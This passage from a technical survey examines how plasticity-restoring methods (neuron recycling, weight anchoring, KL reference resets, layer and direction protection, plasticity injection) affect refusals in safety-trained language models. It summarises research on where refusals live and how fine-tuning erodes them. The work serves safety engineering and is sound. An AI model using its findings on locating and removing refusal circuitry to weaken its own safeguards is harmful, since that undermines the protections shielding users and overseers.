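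PRIME handles the disagreement by pooling every drone's data into one average, which is less suitable for rare dangers. Suppose an engineer scores neurons on 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful requests. If the example neuron responds to all 100, its pooled score is 0.2 and ReDo does not recycle it. If it responds only to one danger, which accounts for 2 of the 100 requests, its pooled score is 0.004 and ReDo recycles it. Scored on the harmful requests alone, the same neuron gets 0.4, which is high enough to avoid recycling even at a threshold of 0.1. An engineer should therefore score each category of input separately and recycle only neurons that are idle in all of them.

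Separate scoring also reduces ReGraMa's blind spot. If the model confidently refuses every request in a batch, gradients shrink across the whole layer, so a neuron's score relative to the layer's average stays about the same.

This remedy can't cover dangers that nobody thought to include. Even within the categories it covers, a neuron that stays silent on 1,000 harmful prompts might still respond to as many as 3 in 1,000 similar ones. Safety tests may share the same gaps, especially if the test prompts come from the same categories as the scoring data. It would be better to keep a few categories out of the scoring data and use them only for testing. If the model still refuses harmful prompts in the scored categories but refuses less reliably in the others, recycling has probably removed neurons that mattered for those refusals.

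### Keeping a copy of the old neuron

Another option is to add a fresh neuron without erasing the old one. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, propose KNIFE, which replaces each selected neuron with three:

- a frozen copy of the original
- a fresh neuron that can learn
- a frozen neuron that cancels the fresh neuron's initial output

Like plasticity injection, this leaves the network's output unchanged at first, even on dangerous inputs that the engineer never considered.

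KNIFE mainly selects "stagnant" neurons, whose gradients are very small relative to their incoming weights. A neuron that stores a well-learned refusal could fit this description, so the frozen copy is an important safeguard. But to save memory, KNIFE later shrinks the frozen neurons gradually and deletes them when their weights approach zero. With a safety-trained model, an engineer should skip this shrinking and deletion and accept two extra neurons for each one treated. As with plasticity injection, the model would still need testing after further training.

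In team battles in the game StarCraft, KNIFE had higher win rates than ReDo, ReGraMa and continual backpropagation. The researchers did not test whether KNIFE preserves any kind of restraint.

### Whether dormancy carries over to transformers

Most of this research uses ReLU networks, in which a neuron can output exactly zero. Many language models use smoother functions, such as GELU or SiLU, which return small negative values for moderately negative inputs, so an idle neuron rarely outputs exactly zero. A threshold of zero would recycle almost no neurons in these models. A higher threshold would remove neurons that still make small contributions on every input, and these could add up over thousands of neurons. In the gated layers of Llama-style models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, so an engineer would have to score the product and reinitialise both sets of incoming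 weights.

The evidence on other activation functions is mixed. Sokar and colleagues tried leaky ReLU, which lets a little signal through for negative inputs. It slightly reduced the number of dormant neurons, and ReDo still prevented the drop in performance. But in the ReGraMa experiments, ReDo did much worse with sigmoid and tanh than with ReLU, and sometimes worse than no treatment. Residual connections and normalisation, both used in transformers, also made activation scores less reliable. ReGraMa did better in these tests, but the team left large transformers to future work.

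Farias and Jozefiak did test recycling in small transformers. They trained a one-layer model with ReLU neurons on the text of *The Tempest*, scrambling the vocabulary for each of 500 tasks. These are the average losses over the last 50 tasks:

| Treatment | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.01 |
| Self-normalised resets | 3.02 |
| Continual backpropagation | 2.94 |
| ReDo | 2.81 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.31 |
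| L2 regularisation and self-normalised resets | 0.26 |
| L2 regularisation of attention weights only, and self-normalised resets | 0.09 |

Recycling idle neurons achieved little by itself because much of the damage was in the attention layers, which have no such neurons to recycle. The attention weights kept growing, and the model's attention narrowed to very few tokens. L2 regularisation, much like weight decay, pulls weights towards zero.

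Recycling may matter more in larger models. When Farias and Jozefiak made the model 16 times larger and trained it with L2 regularisation alone, the share of inactive neurons rose from 0.06% to 32.9%. Adding resets nearly eliminated inactive neurons and cut the loss over the last 50 tasks from 0.41 to 0.33. However, their largest models had only about 5 million parameters. In the GPT-style models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, dormancy did not consistently track the loss of plasticity.

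An engineer who recycles neurons in a language model will therefore probably need to regularise the attention weights too, which carries the same risk to refusals as raising weight decay.

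## Pulling weights toward an earlier state

Anchoring methods pull a model back toward weights it had earlier in training. Because the engineer chooses both the direction and the size of the change, they can work out in advance how it will affect the safety update. The effect depends mostly on whether the anchor weights come from before or after safety training.

### Regularising toward the initial weights

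The simplest anchoring method is L2 Init. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, added a penalty to the training loss $L$ that grows with the distance from the network's initial random weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Regularising toward the initial weights pulls each weight back toward its starting value, whereas ordinary L2 regularisation pulls it toward zero. A fresh network learns readily, so the idea is that weights the current task doesn't need should drift back to where they started, ready for the next task.

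How far a weight drifts back depends on how tightly the current data constrain it. Suppose the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w - w^*)^2$ as a weight $w$ moves away from its best value $w^*$. The penalised loss is then lowest when the weight has gone back a fraction

$$\frac{2\lambda}{h + 2\lambda}$$

of the way to its initial value. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight with $h = 1$ goes back only 2% of the way, and one with $h = 0.02$ goes back half. If a weight matters only for harmful requests and the data contain none, $h$ is zero and the weight eventually returns all the way to its anchor.

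How fast a weight returns depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight whose only gradient comes from the penalty covers half the distance in about 3,500 steps. Adam can be much faster, because it moves such a weight at close to the full learning rate, however small $\lambda$ is. If safety training shifted a weight of 0.02 by 1%, Adam at a typical fine-tuning rate of 0.00001 could undo most of that shift in a few dozen steps. Ordinary text gives most weights some noisy gradient, which would slow this down. Applying the pull as a separate step outside Adam avoids the problem.

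Kumar and colleagues tested L2 Init on five series of image-classification tasks, using small networks. It was among the three best methods in every series, and it matched or beat continual backpropagation in four. Pulling weights toward zero prevented plasticity loss in two series but did poorly in the other three. Networks also learned much less well when the team pulled weights toward new random values at every step instead of toward their initial values.

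### The choice of anchor

Random initial weights would be a poor anchor for a language model, because the pull would also remove what the model learned in pretraining. The pretrained weights are the obvious substitute. Suppose a model has had safety training and then further training that changed its weights by $\delta$, so that its weights are now $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta + \delta$. Moving it a fraction $\alpha = 0.3$ of the way back to the pretrained weights gives

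$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + 0.7\,\Delta + 0.7\,\delta$$

while moving it the same fraction of the way back to the safety-trained weights gives

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta + 0.7\,\delta$$

Both pulls remove 30% of the later training, but only the first removes any of the safety update. Applying the first pull three times would leave $0.7^3$, or about 34%, of the update if nothing rebuilt it between pulls.

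| Anchor | What a 30% pull removes |
|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 30% of everything the model has learned |
| Pretrained weights | 30% of the safety update and of all later training |
| Safety-trained weights | 30% of later training, including any damage it did to refusals |
| A recent snapshot | 30% of what came after the snapshot, but none of the earlier damage |

The safety-trained anchor is therefore the natural choice, but it can restore only the plasticity that the model lost after safety training. It can't restore any plasticity lost during pretraining, because the anchor would lack it too.

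Kumar and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how the anchor affects forgetting. They compared L2 Init with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which pulls toward the weights at the end of each earlier task and holds the most important ones most firmly. The networks learned 20 image tasks in a row:

| Method | Average accuracy while learning | Average change on earlier tasks by the end |
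|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | 81.1% | −63.4 points |
| EWC | 75.8% | −39.0 points |
| Both | 80.0% | −51.1 points |

An anchor from after a task preserved more of that task but reduced new learning somewhat. The team notes that a network that learns less also has less to forget, but the difference in accuracy is probably too small to explain the difference in forgetting. Using both penalties kept most of the new learning and about half of the protection. The team did not tune the strength of either penalty, so a better balance may be possible.

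One variant of L2 Init would offer almost no protection even with a safety-trained anchor. Klein and colleagues describe a method that sorts the current and initial weights of each layer by size and penalises the difference between the two sorted lists. Individual weights can then move more freely, and two weights in the same layer could swap values without penalty. The method would preserve the overall distribution of the weights while the pattern that produces refusals disappeared.

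### Why refusals need not weaken in proportion

Removing 30% of the safety update can reduce refusals by less than 30%. Suppose safety training raised the log-odds of refusing a request from −4 to +4, a 98% probability of refusal. If the log-odds change linearly with the weights, a 30% pull lowers them to 1.6 and the probability to 83%. A model that always gives its most likely reply would still refuse.

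For a more persuasive harmful request, the same training might have raised the log-odds of refusal from −6 to +2. The same pull would lower them to −0.4, reducing the probability of refusal from 88% to 40% and making compliance the more likely reply. A test with only blatant requests could miss this change. The log-odds also may not change in proportion to the weights, because a network's layers interact. An engineer should therefore measure the attack success rate at several values of $\alpha$ and include borderline requests, rather than rely on the width of the safety basin.

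### Merging an over-trained model with its base

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, researchers pulled language models toward earlier weights to restore plasticity. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved it after 2 passes through the data and again after 32. They kept the learning rate constant and switched off weight decay so that the over-training would take full effect.

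The longer training barely changed accuracy on a standard mathematics test, raising it from 15.2% to 15.8%. But the model's next-token predictions became far more certain, with their average entropy falling from 0.184 to 0.024. Reinforcement learning then improved this model less than it improved the model trained for 2 passes.

The researchers repaired the over-trained model in two steps. They first averaged its weights with those of the base model, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. (In the paper, $\alpha$ stands for the share of fine-tuned weights kept, the reverse of its meaning here.) They then reset a small set of neurons to their base-model values, choosing them as follows:

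1. Run both models on sample answers and find the positions where their certainty differs most.
2. At each of these positions, estimate how much every neuron raises the score of the target token.
3. Select the top 1% of neurons for each token, and reset every neuron that makes any of these lists.

For neurons that write directly to the model's running internal state, the contribution is

$$s_i = a_i\,(w_i \cdot d)$$

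where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ its outgoing weights and $d$ the direction that raises the token's score. For the others, they used an estimate based on gradients. The selected neurons clustered in the last few layers, especially in the attention keys and values. The whole repair took three minutes on one GPU.

These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

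| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, merged | Not reported | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, merged and neurons reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Most of the benefit came from merging. A stronger pull improved general ability but weakened mathematics. Without the neuron reset, increasing the pull from 40% to 60% raised the final average on the three general tests from 11.9 to 15.0 and lowered the mathematics average from 19.7 to 18.5.

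The second experiment, which trained Qwen3-8B to handle customer-service tasks with tools, had less clear results. The repair raised the model's final score on retail tasks from 70.3 to 77.0, just below the moderately trained model's 78.3, but its score on airline tasks fell from 19.9 to 17.5. The average over all five tests rose by only 1.4 points.

Neither experiment measured safety. They did not use harmful prompts or count refusals, and the mathematics model had no safety training to lose. The results show that pulling a language model's weights toward those of its base model can restore its ability to improve through reinforcement learning, but they give no direct evidence about refusals.

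Fine-tuned behaviour can respond unevenly to being pulled toward earlier weights. Before any reinforcement learning, accuracy on school mathematics was 31.7% for the over-trained model and 18.5% for the repaired one. On the hardest mathematics test it stayed at about 2.5%, and on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 13.7% to 2.6%. Guessing on ARC would score about 25%, so the repaired model probably no longer reliably answered in a form that the grader could read.

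Reinforcement learning then raised the ARC score to 26.2%, even though the rewards covered only mathematics. Those rewards also required a final answer in a fixed form, which may have restored the habit. A reward for correct mathematics would not restore refusals in this way.

In a safety-trained model, the neuron reset might select the neurons that produce refusals if the sample answers include refusals. The method targets neurons that make the fine-tuned model much more certain than the base model, and safety training makes the model almost certain of a refusal's opening words. Adding harmful requests to the scoring data helps with neuron recycling, which spares active neurons, but here it could cause the refusal neurons to be reset.

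A developer should also check which model "base" refers to. If a single round of fine-tuning taught both a skill and refusals, merging halfway with the pretrained model would halve the safety update. If the developer starts from a safety-trained chat model and over-trains it on a new skill, that chat model is the better model to merge with.

### Anchoring behaviour instead of weights

Reinforcement learning of language models often uses an anchor too, but one that holds the model's outputs in place instead of its weights. Training maximises

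$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, meaning the probabilities the model gives to each possible response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. Engineers estimate it by sampling responses from the current model and averaging $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If the reference has had safety training, the penalty discourages the model from abandoning it.

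This protection is often weak. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so in a run on mathematics it doesn't directly protect refusals. Its strength $\beta$ also tends to be small. The mathematics runs in *When RL Fails after SFT* used 0.001. If the reference refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the current model only 50%, but their responses otherwise match, the divergence is about 1.6. The penalty is then only 0.0016, while rewards in those runs ranged from −1 to 1.

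In long runs, researchers sometimes weaken the anchor further by replacing the reference with the current model, which is called a reference reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can grow to dominate the loss during training, so the policy barely changes. It therefore periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot and restarts the optimiser. ProRL (2025), a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, does much the same for the same reason. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to give shorter answers. Its moving reference lets the model keep progressing but limits each change, because changing too fast can make the model forget how to reason.

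A reference reset doesn't change the model's weights, so a safety test just after it would give the same result as one just before. During later training, however, the penalty keeps the model close to its behaviour at the reset, even if it had already lost some refusals by then, and no longer pulls it back toward the original safety-trained model.

### How small drifts add up

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a formula that shows how far resets can take a model. If training fully solves each stage before the next reset, then after $t$ stages the policy is

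$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. This is the policy that a fixed reference would give with the penalty cut to $\beta/t$. Ten stages therefore weaken the pull toward the original model to a tenth of its strength.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and complying earns 0.05 more reward than refusing. Each stage lowers the log-odds of refusing by $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. With a fixed reference, the refusal rate would settle at 98.4%. With resets, it would fall to 40% after ten stages. The divergence from the original model would reach 2.1, but no single stage would look alarming because the divergence from the latest reference would never exceed about 0.03.

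If the reward is the same for refusing and complying, the formula leaves the refusal rate unchanged, however many resets there are. In real training, the rate can still change because a network uses the same weights for many prompts, so learning mathematics can change how it responds to harmful requests. An engineer should log the divergence from the original safety-trained model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, as well as the divergence from the latest reference.

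A weaker pull toward the original model only partly explains why reference resets help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference whose penalty shrank to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. In theory both lead to the same policy, but resets did better in practice. The paper's proposed explanation is that a moving reference keeps the model close to the good responses it found in the previous round, which a weaker pull toward the original does not ensure.

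### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues propose another reason. They measure how readily a model finds the best responses by its coverage:

$$C_\pi = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}$$

The measure is the average number of attempts needed to produce one of the best responses, so lower is better. In a simple constructed problem, the base model needs at most six attempts. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, steadily raised the average reward on this problem while making the best response exponentially rare. The model then got almost no signal to learn that response, so progress stalled. The paper's term for this is coverage collapse.

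If the penalty for moving away from a fixed base model is strong, the trained model stays too close to it to become very good, but a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal result also lets the best response become rare. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, REINFORCE may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the allowed shortfall to a quarter doubles the exponent.

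Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage without limiting how far the model can eventually go. Huang and colleagues proved that if each of $T$ stages comes close enough to its own optimum, the final shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\beta \log(2C_{\text{base}})}{T}$$

where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the coverage of the base model. For most prompts, the model also keeps producing the best responses at least half as often as the base model did. Their full guarantees for specific algorithms, including simplified versions of PPO, mainly cover models that train one layer of weights on top of fixed features and give a single answer to each prompt. They expect the main ideas to apply more widely. The published methods for DeepSeek and Kimi models also reset the reference.

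Coverage collapse can look like plasticity loss because the reward stops improving in both cases, but a supervised probe would help tell them apart.

The theory gives little assurance that refusals will be preserved. "Best" means highest-scoring under the reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover refusals unless the reward favours them. Even then, a model that used to refuse 99% of the time could drop to 49.5% without violating the guarantee. With 100 stages, the guarantee also allows the model to do worse than that on about a fifth of prompts.

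An engineer who needs resets could add a second penalty, applied only to harmful prompts, that always compares the model with the original safety-trained one. The moving reference would then let the model improve on its task without changing what counts as an acceptable refusal rate.

### Whether models drift back toward pretraining

This matters more if safety-trained models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour anyway. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that they do, and call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When the model is trained on new data, its compression of each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 20,000 times as much data as safety training, compression of the safety data would worsen about 20,000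 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It describes a model that compresses all its data together, whereas real models see pretraining, safety training and new data in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

In one set of experiments, three checkpoints were saved during fine-tuning, then later ones were trained on responses from earlier ones and earlier ones on responses from later ones. Training toward the earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than training toward the later one in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A later checkpoint has also already passed through the earlier state, which might make that state easier to relearn regardless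 of the role of pretraining.

The other experiments tested safety more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Their higher starting point could explain why they lost safety faster, but not why they ended up less safe. The early decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

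These results concern training on unsafe examples, which directly opposes safety training. They don't show that a model will drift back toward its pretrained state when it learns mathematics or code, or after an intervention to restore plasticity. Ji and colleagues also did not test the effect across all of pretraining and alignment.

The results do suggest caution about adding extra safety training as a safeguard. It helped a Llama model withstand random noise in tests by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), but in these experiments it made models more vulnerable to training on unsafe examples. If elasticity also applies to ordinary data, an anchor to the pretrained weights would speed up the loss of safety training already under way, and a reference reset would remove one of the few things counteracting it.

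## Making a reset selective

An engineer could try to restore a model's ability to learn while keeping its refusals by protecting the layers that refusals depend on, restricting the directions in which weights can move, or adding new capacity beside the old network. The evidence on these designs comes from weight transplants, ordinary fine-tuning and game-playing agents.

### Protecting the layers that refusals depend on

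Protection by location takes three steps:

1. Compare checkpoints from before and after safety training to find the layers that contribute most to refusals.
2. Reset only the other layers.
3. Keep the protected layers frozen until the new ones have settled, and test the model before unfreezing anything.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) searched for such layers by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one pair built on Qwen and one on Llama. They tested each hybrid only on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, and counted how many the hybrid refused.

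Across three sets of 30 requests, copying the feed-forward weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. The gap was wider on a larger set of 100, which they used only with the Qwen pair:

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|
| All feed-forward weights | 61 |
| All attention weights | 8 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
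| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| First five, middle five or last five layers | 8 each |
| Feed-forward weights of layers 8 to 11 | 13 |

Part of the gap may arise because feed-forward weights outnumber attention weights, by about seven to one in the Qwen models and four to one in the Llama models. A typical feed-forward weight may therefore matter no more than a typical attention weight.

Zong and colleagues also added the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that recovered the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across both pairs and all three sets of requests. But that block alone recovered only 13 refusals, so a reset that spared only that block would probably destroy most refusals.

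The blocks' effects also aren't additive. In the Llama pair, adding layers 20 to 23 after all the other blocks raised refusals from 12 to 21 out of 30 on one set of requests. On another set, adding the same layers as the seventh block cut refusals from 8 to 4. A block's effect therefore depends on which other blocks are in place and on the test, so an engineer can't rely on a single ranking of layers.

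Sparing the feed-forward weights would also preserve needless refusals. The hybrid with all the feed-forward weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the hybrid with the attention weights.

Freezing the right layers may still not protect the behaviour. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, identified layers that appeared responsible for refusal in six chat models, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on harmful examples. With enough examples, all six models almost stopped refusing, because the damage moved to layers that were still trainable. Freezing helped against accidental contamination. When 5% of a small dataset was harmful, a Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8% to 14%.

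Deliberately harmful data are a harsher test than the clean data an engineer would normally use after a reset. But the trainable layers in these experiments started from working weights, whereas a reset would surround the protected layers with random weights. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) similarly concludes that picking out important components after training may not be enough to preserve safety.

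### Resetting only the last layers

Engineers who use partial resets usually start with the last few layers, because plasticity loss seems to concentrate there. If refusals depend mainly on earlier layers, resetting the last few should leave them largely intact, but the transplants only partly support that premise.

Each hybrid is in effect a safety-trained model with some layers reset to their earlier values. The hybrid that keeps only the first half of the safety-trained layers therefore shows what happens when the second half loses its safety training. In the Qwen pair, it refused 24 of 100 requests. In the Llama pair, it refused 18, 2 and 10 out of 30 on the three sets. Resetting the second half thus removed between 40% and 93% of refusals.

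The last few layers may matter less. In the Qwen pair, adding the feed-forward weights of the last four layers to three other blocks raised refusals from 42 to 52 out of 100. In the Llama pair, adding the last four layers did not increase refusals on any of the three sets. Zong and colleagues did not test the closest comparison, a model in which only the last few layers had lost their safety training.

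A real reset would also be harsher, because it replaces the last layers' weights with random weights rather than earlier weights. The layers below would probably still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations and reused it after harmful training had removed the model's refusals. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifier still rated the harmful one as more harmful 75% to 99.5% of the time. Similar classifiers did almost as well on three base models that had never had safety training.

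The ability to recognise harm therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, while safety training connects that recognition to a refusal. If the last layers were reset, they would have to learn that connection again from examples of refusals. An engineer who checked only whether the model could still recognise harmful requests internally would not notice that the connection was gone.

### Restricting the direction of change

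Another approach leaves every layer trainable but limits how its weights can move. *AsFT* takes the direction from the base model to the safety-trained one and penalises movement away from that line. If $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights since fine-tuning began and $\Delta W_\perp$ is the part perpendicular to the line, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|\Delta W_\perp\|^2$$

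Movement along the line is not penalized, even though the safety update lies along it, because refusals persist after larger moves in this direction than in others.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to classify news articles, with up to 20% harmful examples in the data. The average share of harmful replies fell from 21.5% with plain fine-tuning to 4.1% with the penalty, and accuracy stayed at about 83% to 84%. When the data contained no harmful examples, the share was 2.4% without the penalty and 1.6% with it, so the penalty had little damage to prevent.

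The penalty may work partly by keeping the model close to its original safety-trained weights. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any update is nearly perpendicular to a given line, so penalising the perpendicular part restricts almost all movement. The paper's ablation fits this explanation. Penalising movement along the line did not reduce harmful replies, perhaps because there was so little of it. If so, the penalty would also resist the large changes that restore plasticity, and an engineer could apply it to the training after a reset but hardly to the reset itself.

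Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, protect a set of sensitive directions instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Take 500 examples of harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful replies. Find the directions in which small weight changes most affect the probabilities of those replies.
2. During training on a new subject, remove the part of each gradient that points along those directions.
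3. After each subject, test the model on 200 other harmful prompts. Briefly retrain on safety examples if refusals have fallen too far, then recompute the directions and merge them with the old ones.

If the columns of $V$ are the protected directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the second step replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$g - V V^\top g$$

although the method relaxes this in layers where safety matters less.

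Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on medicine, law and programming in turn. Its combined score for refusals, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary training, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average performance on the three subjects was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with ordinary training. The projection isn't solely responsible for the safety result, since SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's replies to safety examples and retrains when necessary. SafeGrad, an earlier method that only removes conflicting gradients, had a combined safety score of 67.4.

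The choice of optimiser can weaken this protection. Suppose the protected direction is $(2, 1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1, -2)$, which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step after an optimiser reset moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction $(-1, 1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to the protected direction. Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient avoids this problem.

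Protecting directions does little against the random part of a reset. If an engineer protects 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, removing the noise along those directions reduces its squared length by only about a millionth. Protecting directions makes more sense during the training that follows, which pushes weights in consistent directions.

### Why protected directions may not stay protected

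There may be no cleanly separate safety directions to protect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting update that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Both harmfulness and accuracy in mathematics fell. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, but harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases. Any training along the main alignment directions seems to have a large effect, whether useful or harmful.

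Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can drift into sensitive directions even if it starts out avoiding them. A model with two weights shows how. Let refusals depend only on $y$, and let the loss on the new task be

$$L(x, y) = x + xy$$

Training starts at $x = y = 0$, where the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so at first it changes only $x$. After time $t$, $x$ has fallen to about $-t$. The gradient for $y$ equals $x$, so as $x$ becomes negative, training raises $y$, which reaches about $t^2/2$. If the harm to refusals grows with the square of $y$, it grows with the fourth power of time.

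The general argument has the same form. With $\theta^*$ for the safety-trained weights, $g$ for the initial gradient and $H$ for the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, the early change in the weights is

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Springer and colleagues proved that harm grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training under three conditions:

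- a small number of directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of the safe behaviour
- the initial gradient almost completely avoids those directions
- the curvature of the new task, represented by $Hg$, pushes training towards them

Doubling the training time would then multiply the harm by 16, so harm too small to notice after 100 steps could be 256 times as large after 400. The proof applies only near the starting weights, so it doesn't show how far this growth would continue.

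Their experiments supported the first condition. They also showed that harmless data can weaken safety much more in some models than in others. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, the average harmfulness of replies, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in a small Qwen model but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in a small Llama model. The third condition takes too much computation to measure in a language model, so the fourth-power growth remains mainly a theoretical prediction.

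The proof also doesn't directly cover methods that project every step. In the two-weight example, blocking movement in $y$ throughout training would keep $y$ at exactly zero. The stronger objection to projection is that the sensitive directions shift as other weights change, so a fixed set goes out of date. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this kind of drift in the model's internal representations of refusal during ordinary fine-tuning.

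Frequent updates could reduce this problem. SafeAnchor recomputes its directions after each subject. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a penalty for guard models, which screen requests or replies for safety. The penalty updates the importance of each direction every 50 training steps.

A large reset makes the directions harder to update. It changes the network so much that the old directions no longer describe it, and it may also stop the network from refusing, so an engineer would have to restore the refusals before recomputing the directions.

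### Adding capacity without changing outputs

Plasticity injection, the variant of a layer reset that initially leaves outputs unchanged, doesn't require finding safety-relevant weights or directions. It freezes the old final layers as one head, $h_{\text{old}}$, then adds the output of a trainable new head, $h_{\text{new}}$, and subtracts the output of the new head's frozen copy, $h_{\text{copy}}$. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues keep training the earlier layers, which they call the encoder. The new head and its copy initially cancel in both the output and the first gradient that reaches the encoder, so the encoder doesn't receive the arbitrary gradients that an ordinary partial reset produces.

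The guarantee ends with the first training step. If training changes the encoder's output for an input $x$ from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi'(x)$, the network's output changes by

$$\big[h_{\text{old}}(\phi'(x)) - h_{\text{old}}(\phi(x))\big] + \big[h_{\text{new}}(\phi'(x)) - h_{\text{copy}}(\phi'(x))\big]$$

The first bracket is the old head's response to altered inputs. The head's weights are frozen, but it may stop producing a refusal if the encoder represents the request differently. The second bracket is what the new head has learned, which can outweigh a refusal that the old head still produces.

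Nikishin, Oh and colleagues tested plasticity injection on 57 Atari games, usually applying it once, a quarter of the way through training. The agent's overall score was about 20% higher than with resets, shrink-and-perturb or a wider network, none of which significantly improved on the untreated agent. They informally counted 12 games where injection helped consistently, 18 where it helped slightly, 24 where it made little difference and 3 where it did harm.

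Plasticity injection on a copy of the model can also help diagnose plasticity loss. It doubled the final score in Phoenix, where the agent had stopped improving, but made no difference in Assault. In Assault, enemies begin to appear from the sides at around 2,800 points, and the agent had learned that shooting sideways was useless. New capacity could not fix this failure to explore.

Injection should work for language models in principle, but the team did not test it on transformers. It would also make them slower. If the last 4 of 32 layers form the head, each reply requires computing 40 layers, or 25% more. Because injection preserves all outputs, it preserves unwanted behaviors along with refusals.

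Freezing the encoder as well would extend the guarantee. The first bracket would then stay at zero, and removing the new head and its copy would restore the original model exactly. An engineer could also limit how far the new head and its copy together can change any token's score. With a limit of $B$, the gap between two tokens' scores can change by at most $2B$. Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 4 higher than the first word of a harmful answer, which gives it a 98% probability if those are the only options. With $B = 1$, the lead can't fall below 2, so the probability can't fall below 88%.

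Nobody appears to have tried this. Limiting the new head also limits what it can learn, and freezing the encoder prevents it from recovering any plasticity.

### Comparing the three designs

| Design | What the engineer must know beforehand | What is guaranteed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect layers | Which layers refusals depend on | The protected weights don't change, though refusals still might | While the layers stay frozen |
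| Protect directions | Which directions matter, from safety examples or the base model | Small changes have little immediate effect on the measured behaviour | Until the sensitive directions shift |
| Plasticity injection | Where to split the network | Every output stays the same | Until the first training step |

Injection offers the strongest guarantee and requires the least knowledge, but its guarantee lasts the shortest time. It is probably the best starting point when the developer has the extra compute, especially with a frozen encoder. Protecting layers is more useful when memory is tight and the developer still has the checkpoint from before safety training. Protecting directions is better suited to the training that follows either method than to the reset itself.

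### Restraint that lacks a good test

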